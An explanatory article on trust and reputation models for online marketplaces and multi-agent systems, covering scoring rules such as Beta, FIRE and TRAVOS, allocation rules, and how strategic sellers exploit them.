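# Rewarding Reliable Agents with Future Interactions: How Trust Models Do It and How Agents Exploit Them

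## What does it mean to reward reliability with future interactions?

A trust model is a rule that estimates an agent's reliability from its past behaviour and uses the estimate to choose partners. Online marketplaces apply such rules to sellers, and designers of multi-agent systems (networks of programs that hand each other tasks) apply them to software. Choosing reliable agents more often also rewards them with future business, which gives agents that want this business a reason to deliver now. However, an agent that has earned trust can also make money by betraying it.

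Suppose a seller charges 100 for a good that costs 75 to supply, and the buyer pays first. The seller earns 25 by shipping the good, or 100 by keeping the money and shipping nothing. Shipping nothing is defection, which means deliberately breaking a promise for gain. If the seller ships the good and the post office loses it, the seller hasn't defected, though the buyer may not be able to tell the difference.

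The buyer is the trustor, the agent that must choose whom to rely on, and the seller is the trustee. A program that assigns jobs to other programs is also a trustor. The seller's record consists of its past sales and how each one turned out. A trust model reduces this record to a number, the trust score, and an allocation rule uses the scores to decide who gets the next sale. In *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, Hazard and Singh describe about the simplest possible pair of trust model and allocation rule, in which the score is the share of a seller's ratings that are positive and the buyer picks the seller with the highest score. Another allocation rule would be to buy from any seller with a score above 95%.

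An agent's record is different from the score computed from it, and the same record can yield a score that predicts later behavior well or poorly. Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* found, using a large set of eBay data from 1999, that sellers' feedback profiles predicted their later performance, but the net feedback score that eBay computed from those profiles was far from the best predictor available.

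The word "trust" is used less consistently. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) treats the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition as the most widely accepted one. Gambetta defines trust as the probability that one individual assigns to another performing an action on which the first one's welfare depends. Trust is therefore specific to an action, so a seller whom buyers rightly trust with paperbacks may be unreliable with laptops. *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* (Jurca, 2007) uses the word for the decision to rely on somebody. A buyer can expect a seller to deliver and still shop elsewhere, so it is clearer to call the expectation trust and leave the decision to the allocation rule.

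Reputation is what others can learn about a trustee's record, beyond a trustor's own experience. *Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) makes a similar distinction, treating trust as a personal quantity and reputation as a social one. Reputation matters most when the same two parties rarely meet twice. For example, a buyer who wanted only one bicycle and never received it has no future business to withhold, so the seller stands to lose sales only if the next buyer hears about it.

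### Where the idea comes from

Merchants rewarded reliability with future business long before there was a theory of it. Jurca begins with a letter that Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo, sent in the eleventh century to his partner in Alexandria, Yeshua ben Ismail. Khalluf had sold Yeshua's pepper at the low price of 133 because he feared suspicion if he held it any longer. Then new buyers arrived by sea, and he sold his own pepper for 140 to 142. He put that whole sale into the partnership's account, although he announces in the same letter that he wants to end the partnership. Following the economic historian Avner Greif, Jurca explains that both men belonged to the Maghribi traders, a community whose members passed on news of each other's conduct and dealt only with reputable peers. Courts could do little about a cheat overseas, but a trader who lost his reputation would also lose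 his business. The wider system of community reputation declined by the late thirteenth century, when communities had grown so large that a dishonest merchant could change his identity or fake his membership.

Game theorists later worked out the logic by studying repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can base each move on earlier ones. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s are the best-known example. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, then gave trust a mathematical form that programmers could build into artificial agents, and tested it on a population of simple trusting agents. According to *Electronic Reputation Systems*, Pierre Omidyar developed eBay's feedback forum in 1996, the first widely used technology designed for the purpose. After 2000 the subject spread through computer science, above all in work on open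 multi-agent systems, where anyone may add self-interested programs that delegate tasks to one another. Language models that trade and take on jobs for people are the newest agents in this position.

### Finding reliable agents, and making agents reliable

A trust model has two jobs, and treating them as one causes much confusion. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) describe two possible sources of a buyer's uncertainty. Under hidden information, sellers differ in ability and can't control how a transaction turns out. For example, a chef either has talent or doesn't. Under hidden action, sellers are all alike, but each chooses how to behave, as when a restaurant owner chooses between fresh ingredients and cheap ones.

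When a chef lacks talent, the record helps because diners learn this lasting fact and go elsewhere. This is selection, which much of the literature calls signalling. The restaurant owner has no such fixed trait, but the record still helps because the owner knows that diners will read it. This second effect is called incentive, or sanctioning. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis point out that "reputation" means a belief about what the seller is like in the first case and a belief about what the seller will find worthwhile to do in the second.

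A trust model can forecast a seller's behavior accurately and still reward cheating. Suppose the score is the share of good sales, and buyers accept any seller at 95% or above. Our seller ships nineteen orders and cheats on every twentieth, so the score never falls below 95%. The score is an accurate forecast, because in the long run buyers receive their goods nineteen times in twenty. But cheating still pays. An honest sale earns the seller 25 and a dishonest one earns 100, so each cycle of twenty sales earns 19 × 25 + 100 = 575, compared with 500 for twenty honest sales. If buyers instead chose the highest-rated seller, this seller would lose business to any rival with a cleaner record. The incentive therefore depends as much on how buyers use the score to choose sellers as on the score itself.

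It is just as easy to build a system with the opposite failure, one that gives sellers a strong incentive to be honest but is poor at identifying the reliable ones. Suppose buyers permanently drop a seller after a single bad report. A careful seller who loses one parcel is then treated the same as a thief. Jurca notes that several Maghribi traders reported losing their reputations over one wrongful report. And if the threat works on every seller, every record is clean, and buyers can't tell from the records which sellers would have been honest without it.

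Jurca thought that the websites of 2007 were mostly built to inform users rather than to sanction bad conduct. Nearly any eBay seller can post a parcel, so buyers there mainly need sanctioning. Yet eBay and similar sites displayed scores and left users to decide how to interpret them. Buyers did pay less to sellers with weaker reputations, which punished bad conduct to some extent, but nobody had designed the size of the punishment.

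The relative importance of selection and incentive varies from market to market, and Hazard and Singh propose a way to measure it. They compare how much the parties' payoffs change with the choice of partner and how much they change with the parties' behaviour. In their example, two sellers offer laptops that they claim to have refurbished, at $400 and $350. Skipping the work would save one seller $150 and the other $80, and leave the buyer with a laptop worth $200 or $250 instead of about $500. Averaged over the three parties, the choice of partner accounts for about $133 and behaviour for about $167. Selection therefore gets a weight of 0.44 and incentive 0.56 (the paper prints 0.66, but the two weights must add up to one). Hazard and Singh conclude that a reputation system for this market should lean slightly towards sanctioning. The measure requires every party's payoffs, which they concede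 a designer will often have to guess.

In practice, the two jobs also interfere with each other. Once buyers use the record to judge character, an opportunist has a reason to imitate the honest. Game theorists showed this in 1982 with the example of a chain store that loses money whenever it fights a new competitor. As Jurca retells the argument, the store fights the early entrants anyway, because later ones may then think its manager enjoys fighting and stay away. The later entrants' inference is sensible, and the store exploits it. Our seller can exploit buyers' inferences in the same way with a run of honest sales.

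Some designers therefore start with incentives. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, assumes that sellers are opportunistic and studies which feedback designs suit that setting. Nojoumian wants designers to treat the scoring rule as a move in a game against selfish players, so that the rule itself makes good conduct in the players' interest. Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, solve for the rating that draws the most effort from a worker whose prospects depend on it. Under that rating, working harder can lower some of the worker's future ratings, which would be odd if the score were meant only to describe the worker.

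### When is honesty worth more than one theft?

Calculating the incentive also requires the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 now if it comes next period and 81 if it comes the period after. A low δ can mean that the agent is impatient, but Jurca interprets δ as the probability that there will be a next period, since the seller might fall ill or the market might close.

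Now let buyers follow a strict rule. One of them buys from our seller in every period as long as the record is clean, and after a single defection nobody ever buys from that seller again. A seller who stays honest earns 25 now, 25δ next period, 25δ² after that and so on, which adds up to 25/(1−δ). A seller who cheats now earns 100 and then nothing. Take the 25 that an honest sale would bring today off both sides, and honesty is at least as good as cheating when

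δ · 25/(1−δ) ≥ 75, that is, when δ ≥ 0.75.

The left side is the future rent, the discounted profit that the seller expects from keeping its good standing. The right side is the extra gain from one theft, which is 75. At δ = 0.9 the future rent is 225, three times that gain. At δ = 0.5 it is 25, so the seller cheats at once. Jurca interprets δ as the chance of another round. Under that interpretation, a seller with δ = 0.75 can expect three more sales on average, and three honest sales earn exactly 75. Planning to cheat later does not change the result, because the seller faces the same comparison in every period.

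Jurca gives an example with a lower threshold, in which two business partners earn 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If each partner responds to a single betrayal by never cooperating again, cooperating is the better choice whenever δ is above 1/3. (Jurca calls this strategy tit-for-tat, but that name usually refers to a milder strategy that copies the other player's last move and so can return to cooperation.) A partner who cheats gains only 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. In general, δ must be at least the one-off gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period, which is 1/(1+2) for the partners and 75/(75+25) for our seller.

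The loss per period depends on what an excluded agent can earn elsewhere. If our seller could earn 10 a period in another market after being excluded from this one, good standing would be worth only 15 a period, and the threshold would rise to 75/90, or about 0.83. Future rent therefore counts only the profit above what the agent could earn otherwise.

Even a patient seller may not be honest. The folk theorems, a family of results on repeated games, show that when players care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Honest trade is one such pattern, but if buyers expect every seller to cheat, they stay away, and no seller has future business to protect. In the example, a δ above 0.75 makes honest trade possible, but buyers must also expect sellers to be honest.

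The figure of 0.75 also assumes that the stakes are constant, that detection is immediate, and that the seller can foresee no end date. Every sale is worth 100, so the seller never meets one large order that is worth more than all the small ones to come. Every buyer knows of a defection before the next sale, so there is no reputation lag in which the seller can go on cheating. If the seller could foresee an end date, it would cheat on the last sale whatever had gone before, because it would have no future sales to lose. The same reasoning would then apply to the sale before that, and so on back to the first.

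Finally, the seller must not be able to drop a bad record by coming back under a new name, which Nojoumian calls a re-entry attack. In Hazard and Singh's auction example, opening a fresh account takes an agent time worth about fifty cents. If buyers require only a clean record, a seller who can return that cheaply keeps nearly all of the 75.

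## How does a trust model turn a record into a score?

The most obvious score, the share of sales that went well, works badly on short records. A seller with one good sale scores 100%, and so does a seller with a thousand. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule that avoids this. For a seller with s successful sales and f failed ones, the score is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

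A new seller starts at 1/2. One good sale raises the score to 2/3, and a thousand raise it to 0.999. A sale that goes wrong counts as failed, whether or not the seller defected.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. Suppose the seller delivers with some fixed probability that the buyer doesn't know, and the buyer at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The buyer then updates this belief after each sale. After s successes and f failures, the weight the buyer puts on any value p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. This curve is a beta distribution, which gives the scoring rule its name, and its average is the score above.

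### Why a long record hides a new defection

A seller with 8 successes and 2 failures scores 9/12 = 0.75, while one with 80 successes and 20 failures scores 81/102 = 0.794. Both delivered 80% of the time, but the starting belief of 1/2 lowers the score more when the record is short. If each seller fails once more, the first falls to 9/13 = 0.692 and the second only to 81/103 = 0.786.

In general, one failure lowers the score by the old score divided by n + 3, where n is the number of sales so far. A smaller drop for a longer record makes sense if the seller's reliability is constant, because a buyer who has seen a hundred sales already has a good estimate of it, and one more missing parcel is probably bad luck. But if both sellers now stop shipping for good, the first seller's score reaches 0.5 after 6 thefts, while the second seller can steal 60 times before the score gets that low.

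Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, to account for changes in behaviour. Before adding each new sale, the scorekeeper multiplies the old totals of successes and failures by λ. With λ = 0.9, the latest sale counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 10, so even the longest record counts as no more than ten sales. A seller with a long perfect record scores 11/12, or 0.917, and one failure lowers this to 0.833. Without forgetting, a failure after a hundred perfect sales would lower the score only from 0.990 to 0.981.

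The difference is larger when the seller keeps failing. In one of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, a seller gets 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the final score is 0.5, the same as for a seller with no reports. With λ = 0.9, it is 0.14.

Forgetting has drawbacks too. It discounts bad behaviour along with good, so at λ = 0.9 a theft loses half its weight within seven sales. It also limits how high a score can go. At λ = 0, only the last sale counts, and a perfect seller never scores above 2/3. Even at λ = 0.9, a seller with a thousand clean sales scores 0.917, barely more than the 0.914 of a seller with thirty.

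Jøsang and Ismail also let each report's weight depend on the value of the transaction, so that many small sales can't dominate the score. Suppose a seller has completed forty sales worth 5 each. If every sale counts equally, the score is 41/42 = 0.976. If a sale worth 100 counts as one full observation, the forty sales count as two observations, and the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

### Scores that treat gains and losses differently

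Yu and Singh (2000), in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, wanted reputations to be "hard to build up, but easy to tear down". Their score T runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0. A good interaction adds evidence α, and a defection adds negative evidence β, which the designer makes larger in size than α. For a seller with a positive score, the update after a success is

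T + α(1 − T),

and the update after a defection is

(T + β) / (1 − the smaller of |T| and |β|).

Mirror-image formulas apply when T is negative. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White run simulations with several settings, including α = 0.1 and β = −0.2. With these values, eight successes in a row raise a new seller's score to 0.57. One defection then cuts it to 0.46, and a second cuts it to 0.33.

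The order of events doesn't affect the final score. A seller who fails twice and then succeeds eight times also ends at 0.33. As long as the score stays positive, each success multiplies the seller's distance from a perfect score by 0.9 and each defection divides it by 0.8, and these operations give the same result in any order. Each defection therefore cancels the same number of successes, whatever the score.

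Under Yu and Singh's rule, a seller at 0.6 who defects falls to 0.5, but a seller at 0.95 falls only to 0.94. The rule punishes the most trusted sellers less than those of middling reputation, even though the most trusted have the most trust to abuse. The score also doesn't measure the share of sales that go well. With these settings, the record of 80 successes and 20 failures earns 0.98, three times the score for 8 and 2, because surplus successes keep accumulating.

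### Scores that count recent behaviour more

*REGRET* and FIRE, two models for societies of software agents, both average past ratings and give recent ones more weight. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* uses ratings from −1 (absolutely negative) to 1 (absolutely positive). In the simplest version of its rule, a rating's weight is proportional to its arrival time. If ten ratings arrive one per period, the tenth counts ten times as much as the first. With successes rated 1 and failures −1, eight successes followed by two failures give a score of (36 − 19)/55 = 0.31, while two failures followed by eight successes give 0.89.

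Even with this weighting, a new failure counts for little in a long record, because the latest of n ratings carries only 2/(n + 1) of the total weight. Sabater and Sierra therefore also dropped all but the latest 20 ratings when they tested their model, Regret, on a fraudster. The fraudster reached a reputation of 2,400 on a scale from 0 to 3,000 over 66 interactions, then behaved like someone worth 720 for the next 134. Regret's score fell quickly, but the plain average that Amazon Auctions used at the time did not. If the first 66 ratings averaged 2,400, a plain average would still be about 2,000 after 20 bad interactions, while a window of 20 ratings would contain only bad ones.

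Sabater and Sierra's model also calculates how reliable each score is. Reliability rises with the number of ratings, up to a limit set by the designer, and falls when the ratings differ. The model can combine scores for different aspects of an agent's performance into an overall score. In their example, a seller's overall score is based 20% on delivery date, 20% on price and 60% on product quality.

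FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) introduced in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, keeps the weighted average but makes the weights shrink exponentially with age. A rating's weight is e^(−age/c), where e is about 2.718 and c is a constant the designer chooses. With c = 8 and one sale per period, each rating counts about 12% less than the next newer one, and a rating loses half its weight in about five and a half periods. The latest rating carries at least 11.75% of the total weight, however long the record is.

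The table applies the four rules to the same records. All scores are on a scale from −1 to 1, so the Beta score of 0.75 becomes 0.50. Yu and Singh's rule uses α = 0.1 and β = −0.2, FIRE uses c = 8, and neither the Beta rule nor Regret discards old ratings.

| Rule | 8 successes, then 2 failures | 2 failures, then 8 successes | Fall from one failure after 10 successes | Fall from one failure after 100 successes |
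|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Yu–Singh | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 | less than 0.001 |
| Regret | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| FIRE | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Only FIRE still reacts strongly to a failure after a hundred successes, but it reacts just as strongly when an honest seller loses a parcel.

### Using other buyers' reports

A buyer who has never dealt with a seller can ask people who have. Under the Beta rule, the buyer combines their reports by adding up the successes and the failures. If one person has seen 8 successes and 2 failures and another has seen 3 successes and 1 failure, the combined record is 11 successes and 3 failures, which gives a score of 12/16 = 0.75.

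*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) gives three conditions for such a pooled record to be as good as first-hand experience: the seller must treat all buyers alike, the buyers must agree on what counts as a success, and they must report truthfully. Since these conditions often fail, a buyer who uses TRAVOS relies on first-hand experience when there is enough of it. To judge whether there is enough, the buyer computes the Beta score and then a confidence value, which is the share of the area under the beta curve within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, a record of 8 successes and 2 failures gives a confidence of about 0.58, and a record of 80 and 20 gives about 0.99. A buyer who requires 0.9 would consult other buyers, called witnesses, only in the first case.

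FIRE draws on more sources. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how it combines first-hand experience and witness reports with rules about roles (for example, that members of the same organisation tend to serve each other well) and references that the seller supplies. It weights each source by its importance and reliability. References help newcomers to a market, who may not know any witnesses, but a seller has no reason to pass on unfavourable references.

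### What false reports do, and how models discount them

False reports can do a lot of damage to a score if the model simply adds them in. Ten invented successes raise the score of our seller with 8 successes and 2 failures from 0.75 to 0.86, and ten invented failures lower it from 0.75 to 0.41. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, call the first attack ballot-stuffing and the second bad-mouthing. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the sale went through.

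A witness can also lie about how many observations it has made. Teacy and colleagues give an example in which a seller's record averages 0.6585 over about 800 observations. If a witness reports 50% success over about 400 observations, the score falls to 0.607. If the witness instead claims about 10,000 observations, the score falls to 0.512, and the original record hardly matters.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to discount each report by the standing of the person who makes it. If the witness has R good and F bad marks in the buyer's eyes, and reports s successes and f failures, then the buyer credits the seller with

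2Rs / ((F + 2)(s + f + 2) + 2R)

successes, and uses the same formula with f in place of s on top for failures. A single good report counts as 0.997 of a success if the witness has 1,000 good marks and no bad ones. It counts as half if the witness has three good marks, 0.29 if the witness has three good and three bad, and nothing if the witness is unknown. The weakness is that a witness usually earns these marks by trading well. A seller who ships every parcel on time may still lie about a competitor.

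TRAVOS avoids this by keeping a separate record of each witness's accuracy. The buyer divides the range of success rates, from 0 to 100%, into five equal bins. If a witness reports that a seller succeeds 70% of the time, the buyer looks up the witness's earlier reports between 60% and 80% and checks how those sellers then performed. The buyer uses these outcomes to estimate the probability ρ that the seller's true success rate lies in that bin. The lower ρ is, the further the buyer moves the report towards complete ignorance, leaving it unchanged at ρ = 1 and giving it no effect at ρ = 0.

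The adjustment sharply discounts exaggerated reports because it changes the width of the beta curve instead of the raw counts. A witness with no history has a ρ of 0.2, since one bin covers a fifth of the scale. If that witness reports 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, the buyer counts fewer than one of each.

Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 sellers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of what they believed, so if they thought a seller was 90% reliable, they reported 10%. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta system that ignores reports far from the average. Whenever liars were present, TRAVOS estimated the sellers' reliability at least as well as the Beta system, and it improved as buyers learned which witnesses to ignore. The Beta system did slightly better when all the witnesses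 were merely imprecise and the buyer had little experience of them, because random errors tend to average out.

Learning takes time, however. When half the witnesses lied and buyers had only ten past dealings with each witness, buyers who combined reports with their own experience did worse for a while than buyers who used their own experience alone. This did not happen with twenty dealings. When every witness lied, both systems did worse than a buyer who assumed that every seller was 50% reliable.

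Wang and colleagues measured how much an ideal reader could learn about what a witness really saw from the witness's ratings. If half the witnesses are honest, the other half always lie, and the reader can never check, the ratings carry no information. If the reader can check each past rating accurately, attackers can make a series of ten ratings worthless only when no more than about one witness in a thousand is honest. Against such a reader, an attacker who tells the truth at first to gain credibility and then switches to lies does no more harm than one who lies from the beginning. The most harmful attackers mix truth and lies from the start, but lie more often. These results set a limit on what an ideal reader could learn, and a buyer who just adds up the reports will learn much less.

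### How trust passes along a network

Often a buyer doesn't know anyone who has dealt with the seller, but can reach such a witness through a chain of referrals. In Yu and Singh's model, the buyer multiplies the trust scores along the chain. If Ann trusts Bob at 0.8 and Bob trusts Carol at 0.5, Ann's trust in Carol through Bob is 0.4. If either score is negative, the result is negative. When several chains lead to the same witness, Ann uses only the one that gives the witness the highest score, so she doesn't count the same testimony twice.

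Agents in this model also share gossip without being asked. An agent who hears gossip ignores it if the source has a negative score. Otherwise, the agent multiplies the source's claim by its own trust in the source and treats the result as a new experience. Suppose Ann rates a seller at 0.6, and a source whom she trusts at 0.5 reports −0.6. The report counts as an experience of −0.3, and Ann's score for the seller falls to 0.43. Gossip spreads both accurate warnings and slander quickly. In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2003) concede that the earlier mechanism doesn't fully protect against false ratings from malicious agents.

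EigenTrust gives each user a single score that depends on the whole network. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* for file sharing, where people download files from each other's computers and some of the files are fake. Each user counts the good downloads from every other user, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces negative results with zero. The user then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the trust they give adds up to 1. A user's global score is the sum of the trust they receive from others, weighted by each giver's own global score.

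Repeated calculation, called power iteration, resolves this apparent circularity. Suppose Ann gives 75% of her trust to Bob and 25% to Carol, Bob gives all of his to Ann, and Carol splits hers equally between Ann and Bob. Everyone starts at 1/3. After one round, Ann has 0.50, Bob 0.42 and Carol 0.08. After the second, they have 0.46, 0.42 and 0.13, and the scores soon settle at 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12. These scores are shares of a fixed total, so Ann's 0.47 is not the probability that her next file is genuine.

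Because each user's trust is divided into shares, a user who praises an accomplice ten thousand times still passes on no more than their own score. A group of liars who trust only each other could still trap all the trust that flows into the group, so the full method gives a fixed part of the weight in every round to a few users whom the designers trust in advance. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust significantly reduced the number of fake files that people downloaded. However, the method replaces negative numbers with zero, so a known cheat looks the same as a stranger.

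### Why strategic agents break these rules

The Beta rule assumes that a seller has the same probability of success in every transaction. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) call this a static model. Teacy and colleagues admit that TRAVOS makes the same assumption and that it is often unsafe. Forgetting factors and recency weights relax it by letting the probability change, but they still treat the recent past as a fair sample of the near future. Regret and FIRE rely on this as much as the Beta rule does, even though neither starts from a probability model. Yu and Singh's score and EigenTrust don't estimate a probability at all, but anyone who uses them to choose a partner still assumes that past conduct will continue.

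The assumption is reasonable for a seller whose failures come from clumsiness or bad luck, but a strategic seller decides whether to deliver each order based on what there is to gain. Suppose a seller ships every order below 1,000 and steals every larger one. After 98 small orders, the Beta score is 0.99, and with a margin of 0.1 the TRAVOS confidence is above 0.999. If somebody then orders goods worth 5,000, the true chance of delivery is zero. Forgetting doesn't help here, because the record contains no earlier failure to give more weight to.

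A seller can also choose its behavior based on its current score. If our seller ships whenever its score is below 0.9 and steals whenever it is 0.9 or higher, it steals only from the buyers who have the most reason to feel safe.

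## How does a score decide who gets the next interaction?

Suppose a buyer keeps Beta scores for four sellers. Sellers A, B and C have each made 18 sales. A delivered 17 times and scores 0.90, B delivered 15 times and scores 0.80, and C delivered 5 times and scores 0.30. Seller D is new and scores 0.50. The buyer has 100 more purchases to make and needs an allocation rule to divide them among the sellers.

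The buyer could always choose the seller with the highest score. Yu calls this the greedy approach and describes it as the most common one in research on trust models. The buyer could instead set a minimum score, say 0.75, and choose at random among the sellers who reach it. Under proportional selection, a seller's chance of getting each purchase is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, which is 0.90/2.50 = 36% for A. The buyer could also choose the seller with the highest score most of the time and use the remaining purchases as trials. In the version below, which computer scientists call ε-greedy, the buyer picks one of the four sellers at random in a fraction ε of purchases, here 12%.

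The table assumes that the scores stay fixed over the 100 purchases and match each seller's true chance of delivering.

| Rule | A (0.90) | B (0.80) | C (0.30) | D (new, 0.50) | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Minimum of 0.75 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| In proportion to score | 36 | 32 | 12 | 20 | 72 |
| Highest score, with 12% random trials | 91 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 87 |

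Choosing the highest score gets the most deliveries if the scores are right, but it lets A steal twice without losing business, because A would still score 0.82, ahead of B. After a third theft, A would fall to 0.78, below B, and lose every later sale. If the rule is instead a minimum score of 0.75, A can steal four times without losing a sale.

Under proportional selection, each theft costs A a little future business. If A cheats on its next sale instead of delivering, its share of the following 100 purchases falls from about 36.1 to 34.9. At a profit of 25 per sale, A loses about 31, while the theft gains it 75. The buyer can strengthen the incentive to deliver by making the shares proportional to a power of the score. With squared scores the theft costs A about 67, and with cubed scores about 101, which is more than it gains. At the extreme, the buyer gives all its business to one supplier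 until that supplier cheats.

### Newcomers can't earn a score without sales

If the buyer always chooses the highest score, or requires a score of at least 0.75, D gets no sales. Its score then stays at 0.50 even if D would have delivered every time. C gets no sales either, but there is evidence against it.

Trials solve this slowly. A perfectly reliable D needs nine sales to overtake A, because nine successes give it a score of 10/11, or 0.91. At three trials per 100 purchases, that takes about 300 purchases, or 75 if the buyer gives all the trials to D. But giving newcomers more trials also gives more to cheats who return under new names, which is why some systems impose a waiting period on newcomers instead.

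Some rules vary how much a buyer experiments. Yu describes one in which the buyer sorts sellers into four groups by how well it knows them, and tries the less familiar ones only if too few of the most familiar have good reputations. In another, the buyer keeps two scores for each seller, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. When the two diverge, sellers' behaviour has probably changed, so the buyer experiments more. Yu notes that buyers who use these methods still end up choosing the best-rated seller they know.

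The best-known method of this kind is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". The buyer adds a bonus to each seller's average result and picks the seller with the highest total. In the standard version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of the current purchase and n is the number of earlier purchases from that seller. The bonus is large for a seller the buyer has hardly tried and shrinks as the buyer makes more purchases from that seller.

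In the example, A has an average of 0.94 and a bonus of about 0.67, for a total of 1.61. The buyer tries D first because it has no record. If D steals, its average is 0 but its bonus is 2.84, so the buyer tries it again. Even if D steals every time, it gets four purchases this way and takes 100 from each, or 400 in total. UCB works well when a bad result only provides information, but here each bad result also loses the buyer 100.

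### What happens when the best-rated agents have too much work

These calculations assume that A can fill any number of orders. According to Yu, most trust models make this assumption, which is generally valid for software that provides digital services but not for people or physical goods. Suppose A can ship only 60 of the 100 orders on time, and the buyer counts late deliveries as failures. A delivers 54 orders on time, so its record becomes 71 successes and 47 failures. Its score falls to 0.60, although A is as careful as before. The buyer then switches to B, which may also receive more orders than it can ship on time.

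Yu calls this the reputation damage problem and demonstrates it in a simulation with 1,000 trustors and 200 trustees. Half of the trustees produced correct results 90% of the time, and the other half 10%. Each trustee could handle at most ten requests, and a result that took more than three time steps counted as a failure. In every time step, each trustor needed one job done. It picked a trustee at random 15% of the time and otherwise chose the trustee with the best record it knew of.

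The good trustees' reputations rose and fell in cycles. A trustee with a modest reputation received few requests, so it completed them well and on time, and its reputation rose. More trustors then chose it, its queue grew, jobs ran late and its reputation fell. Over 500 time steps, the reputations of good trustees averaged about 0.53 in one run and 0.43 in another, far below their true reliability of 0.9. The runs differed in whether trustees regularly cleared overdue requests from their queues and told the trustors.

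*A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents*, by Yu, Miao and colleagues, argues that reputation scores become a poor guide when trustors concentrate their requests on a few reputable trustees to minimise risk. Each trustor's choice is sensible on its own, but together these choices make the score partly a measure of how crowded a trustee is. This also weakens the incentive to be reliable, because a trustee that expects to lose its good standing through overwork has less to gain from protecting it.

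Konorski notes in *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity* that a high reputation can hurt a trustee when all its customers share the same resources. If the trustee reserves separate resources for each customer, one customer's request doesn't delay another's.

Otherwise, the buyers need to spread their orders. In the table, a minimum score halves A's load and lowers expected deliveries by only five, and A can then ship everything on time. Yu treats the choice of trustee as a congestion game, in which each player's delay depends on how many others choose the same resource, as it does for commuters on public transport. Yu proposes one method for systems with a trusted central coordinator and another that helps individual trustees decide how many requests to accept. In simulations, both produced significantly higher total welfare than existing selection methods.

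### Trust units as a licence to trade

If a market requires only a minimum score, for example 0.75, a seller can earn that score through sales worth 5 and then take an order for 5,000. *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces* (Kerr, 2007) proposes a mechanism called Basic Trunits, which sets a higher requirement for more valuable sales. Each seller has a balance of trust units, or trunits, in an account with the market operator. To make a sale worth V, the seller must lock up V/r units, where r is a ratio set by the operator. If the buyer is satisfied, the operator returns the units plus a fraction p of them as a bonus. Otherwise, the seller loses them.

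With r = 5 and p = 0.2, our seller locks up 20 units for a sale worth 100. It gets back 24 if it delivers and nothing if it cheats. A seller that starts with only 20 units can't make another sale if it cheats, but after ten honest sales it has 60 units and can have three orders open at once.

Under these rules, a seller that builds trust on small sales must sell a lot honestly before it can take a large order. Each unit of money in honest sales earns p/r trust units, and a sale worth V requires V/r. A seller that starts with almost no trust must therefore make honest sales worth V/p before it can take an order worth V. With p = 0.2, it must sell 500 honestly before its first order for 100. To steal from an order worth 5,000, it must first make honest sales worth 25,000.

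Whether cheating pays depends on how much the seller can do with its units. A seller that cheats on a sale worth 100 ends up with 24 fewer units than if it had delivered. Those units would have covered sales of 120 and earned a profit of 30 in every later period. After three periods, the lost profit exceeds the extra 75 the seller gained by cheating, if the seller is patient and has enough customers. But a seller with 200 units and only one customer at a time can forfeit 20 without losing any business, and a seller about to leave the market no longer needs its units.

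Kerr's extension, Commodity Trunits, lets traders buy and sell trust units. A seller that has more than it needs, or plans to leave, then loses something it could have sold by cheating. Trading also lets newcomers buy their first units. Otherwise the operator must hand some out, because a seller with none can't make the sales that earn them.

Basic Trunits treats newcomers more equally than a buyer who looks for the highest score does. Every seller with enough units is eligible, and buyers can choose between eligible sellers by product and price. A new seller with 20 units competes for an order of 100 on the same terms as an established seller with 2,000.

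Kerr also explains why the operator shouldn't demand cash deposits instead of using trust units. If the seller pays 60 for a good that it sells for 100, a deposit of 50 is too small, because cheating earns 50 and delivering earns 40. A large enough deposit on every open order would tie up a lot of a busy seller's money. Whoever receives the forfeited deposits would also gain from false complaints. Trust units cost the operator nothing to create, and a seller that loses them unfairly loses future sales but no cash.

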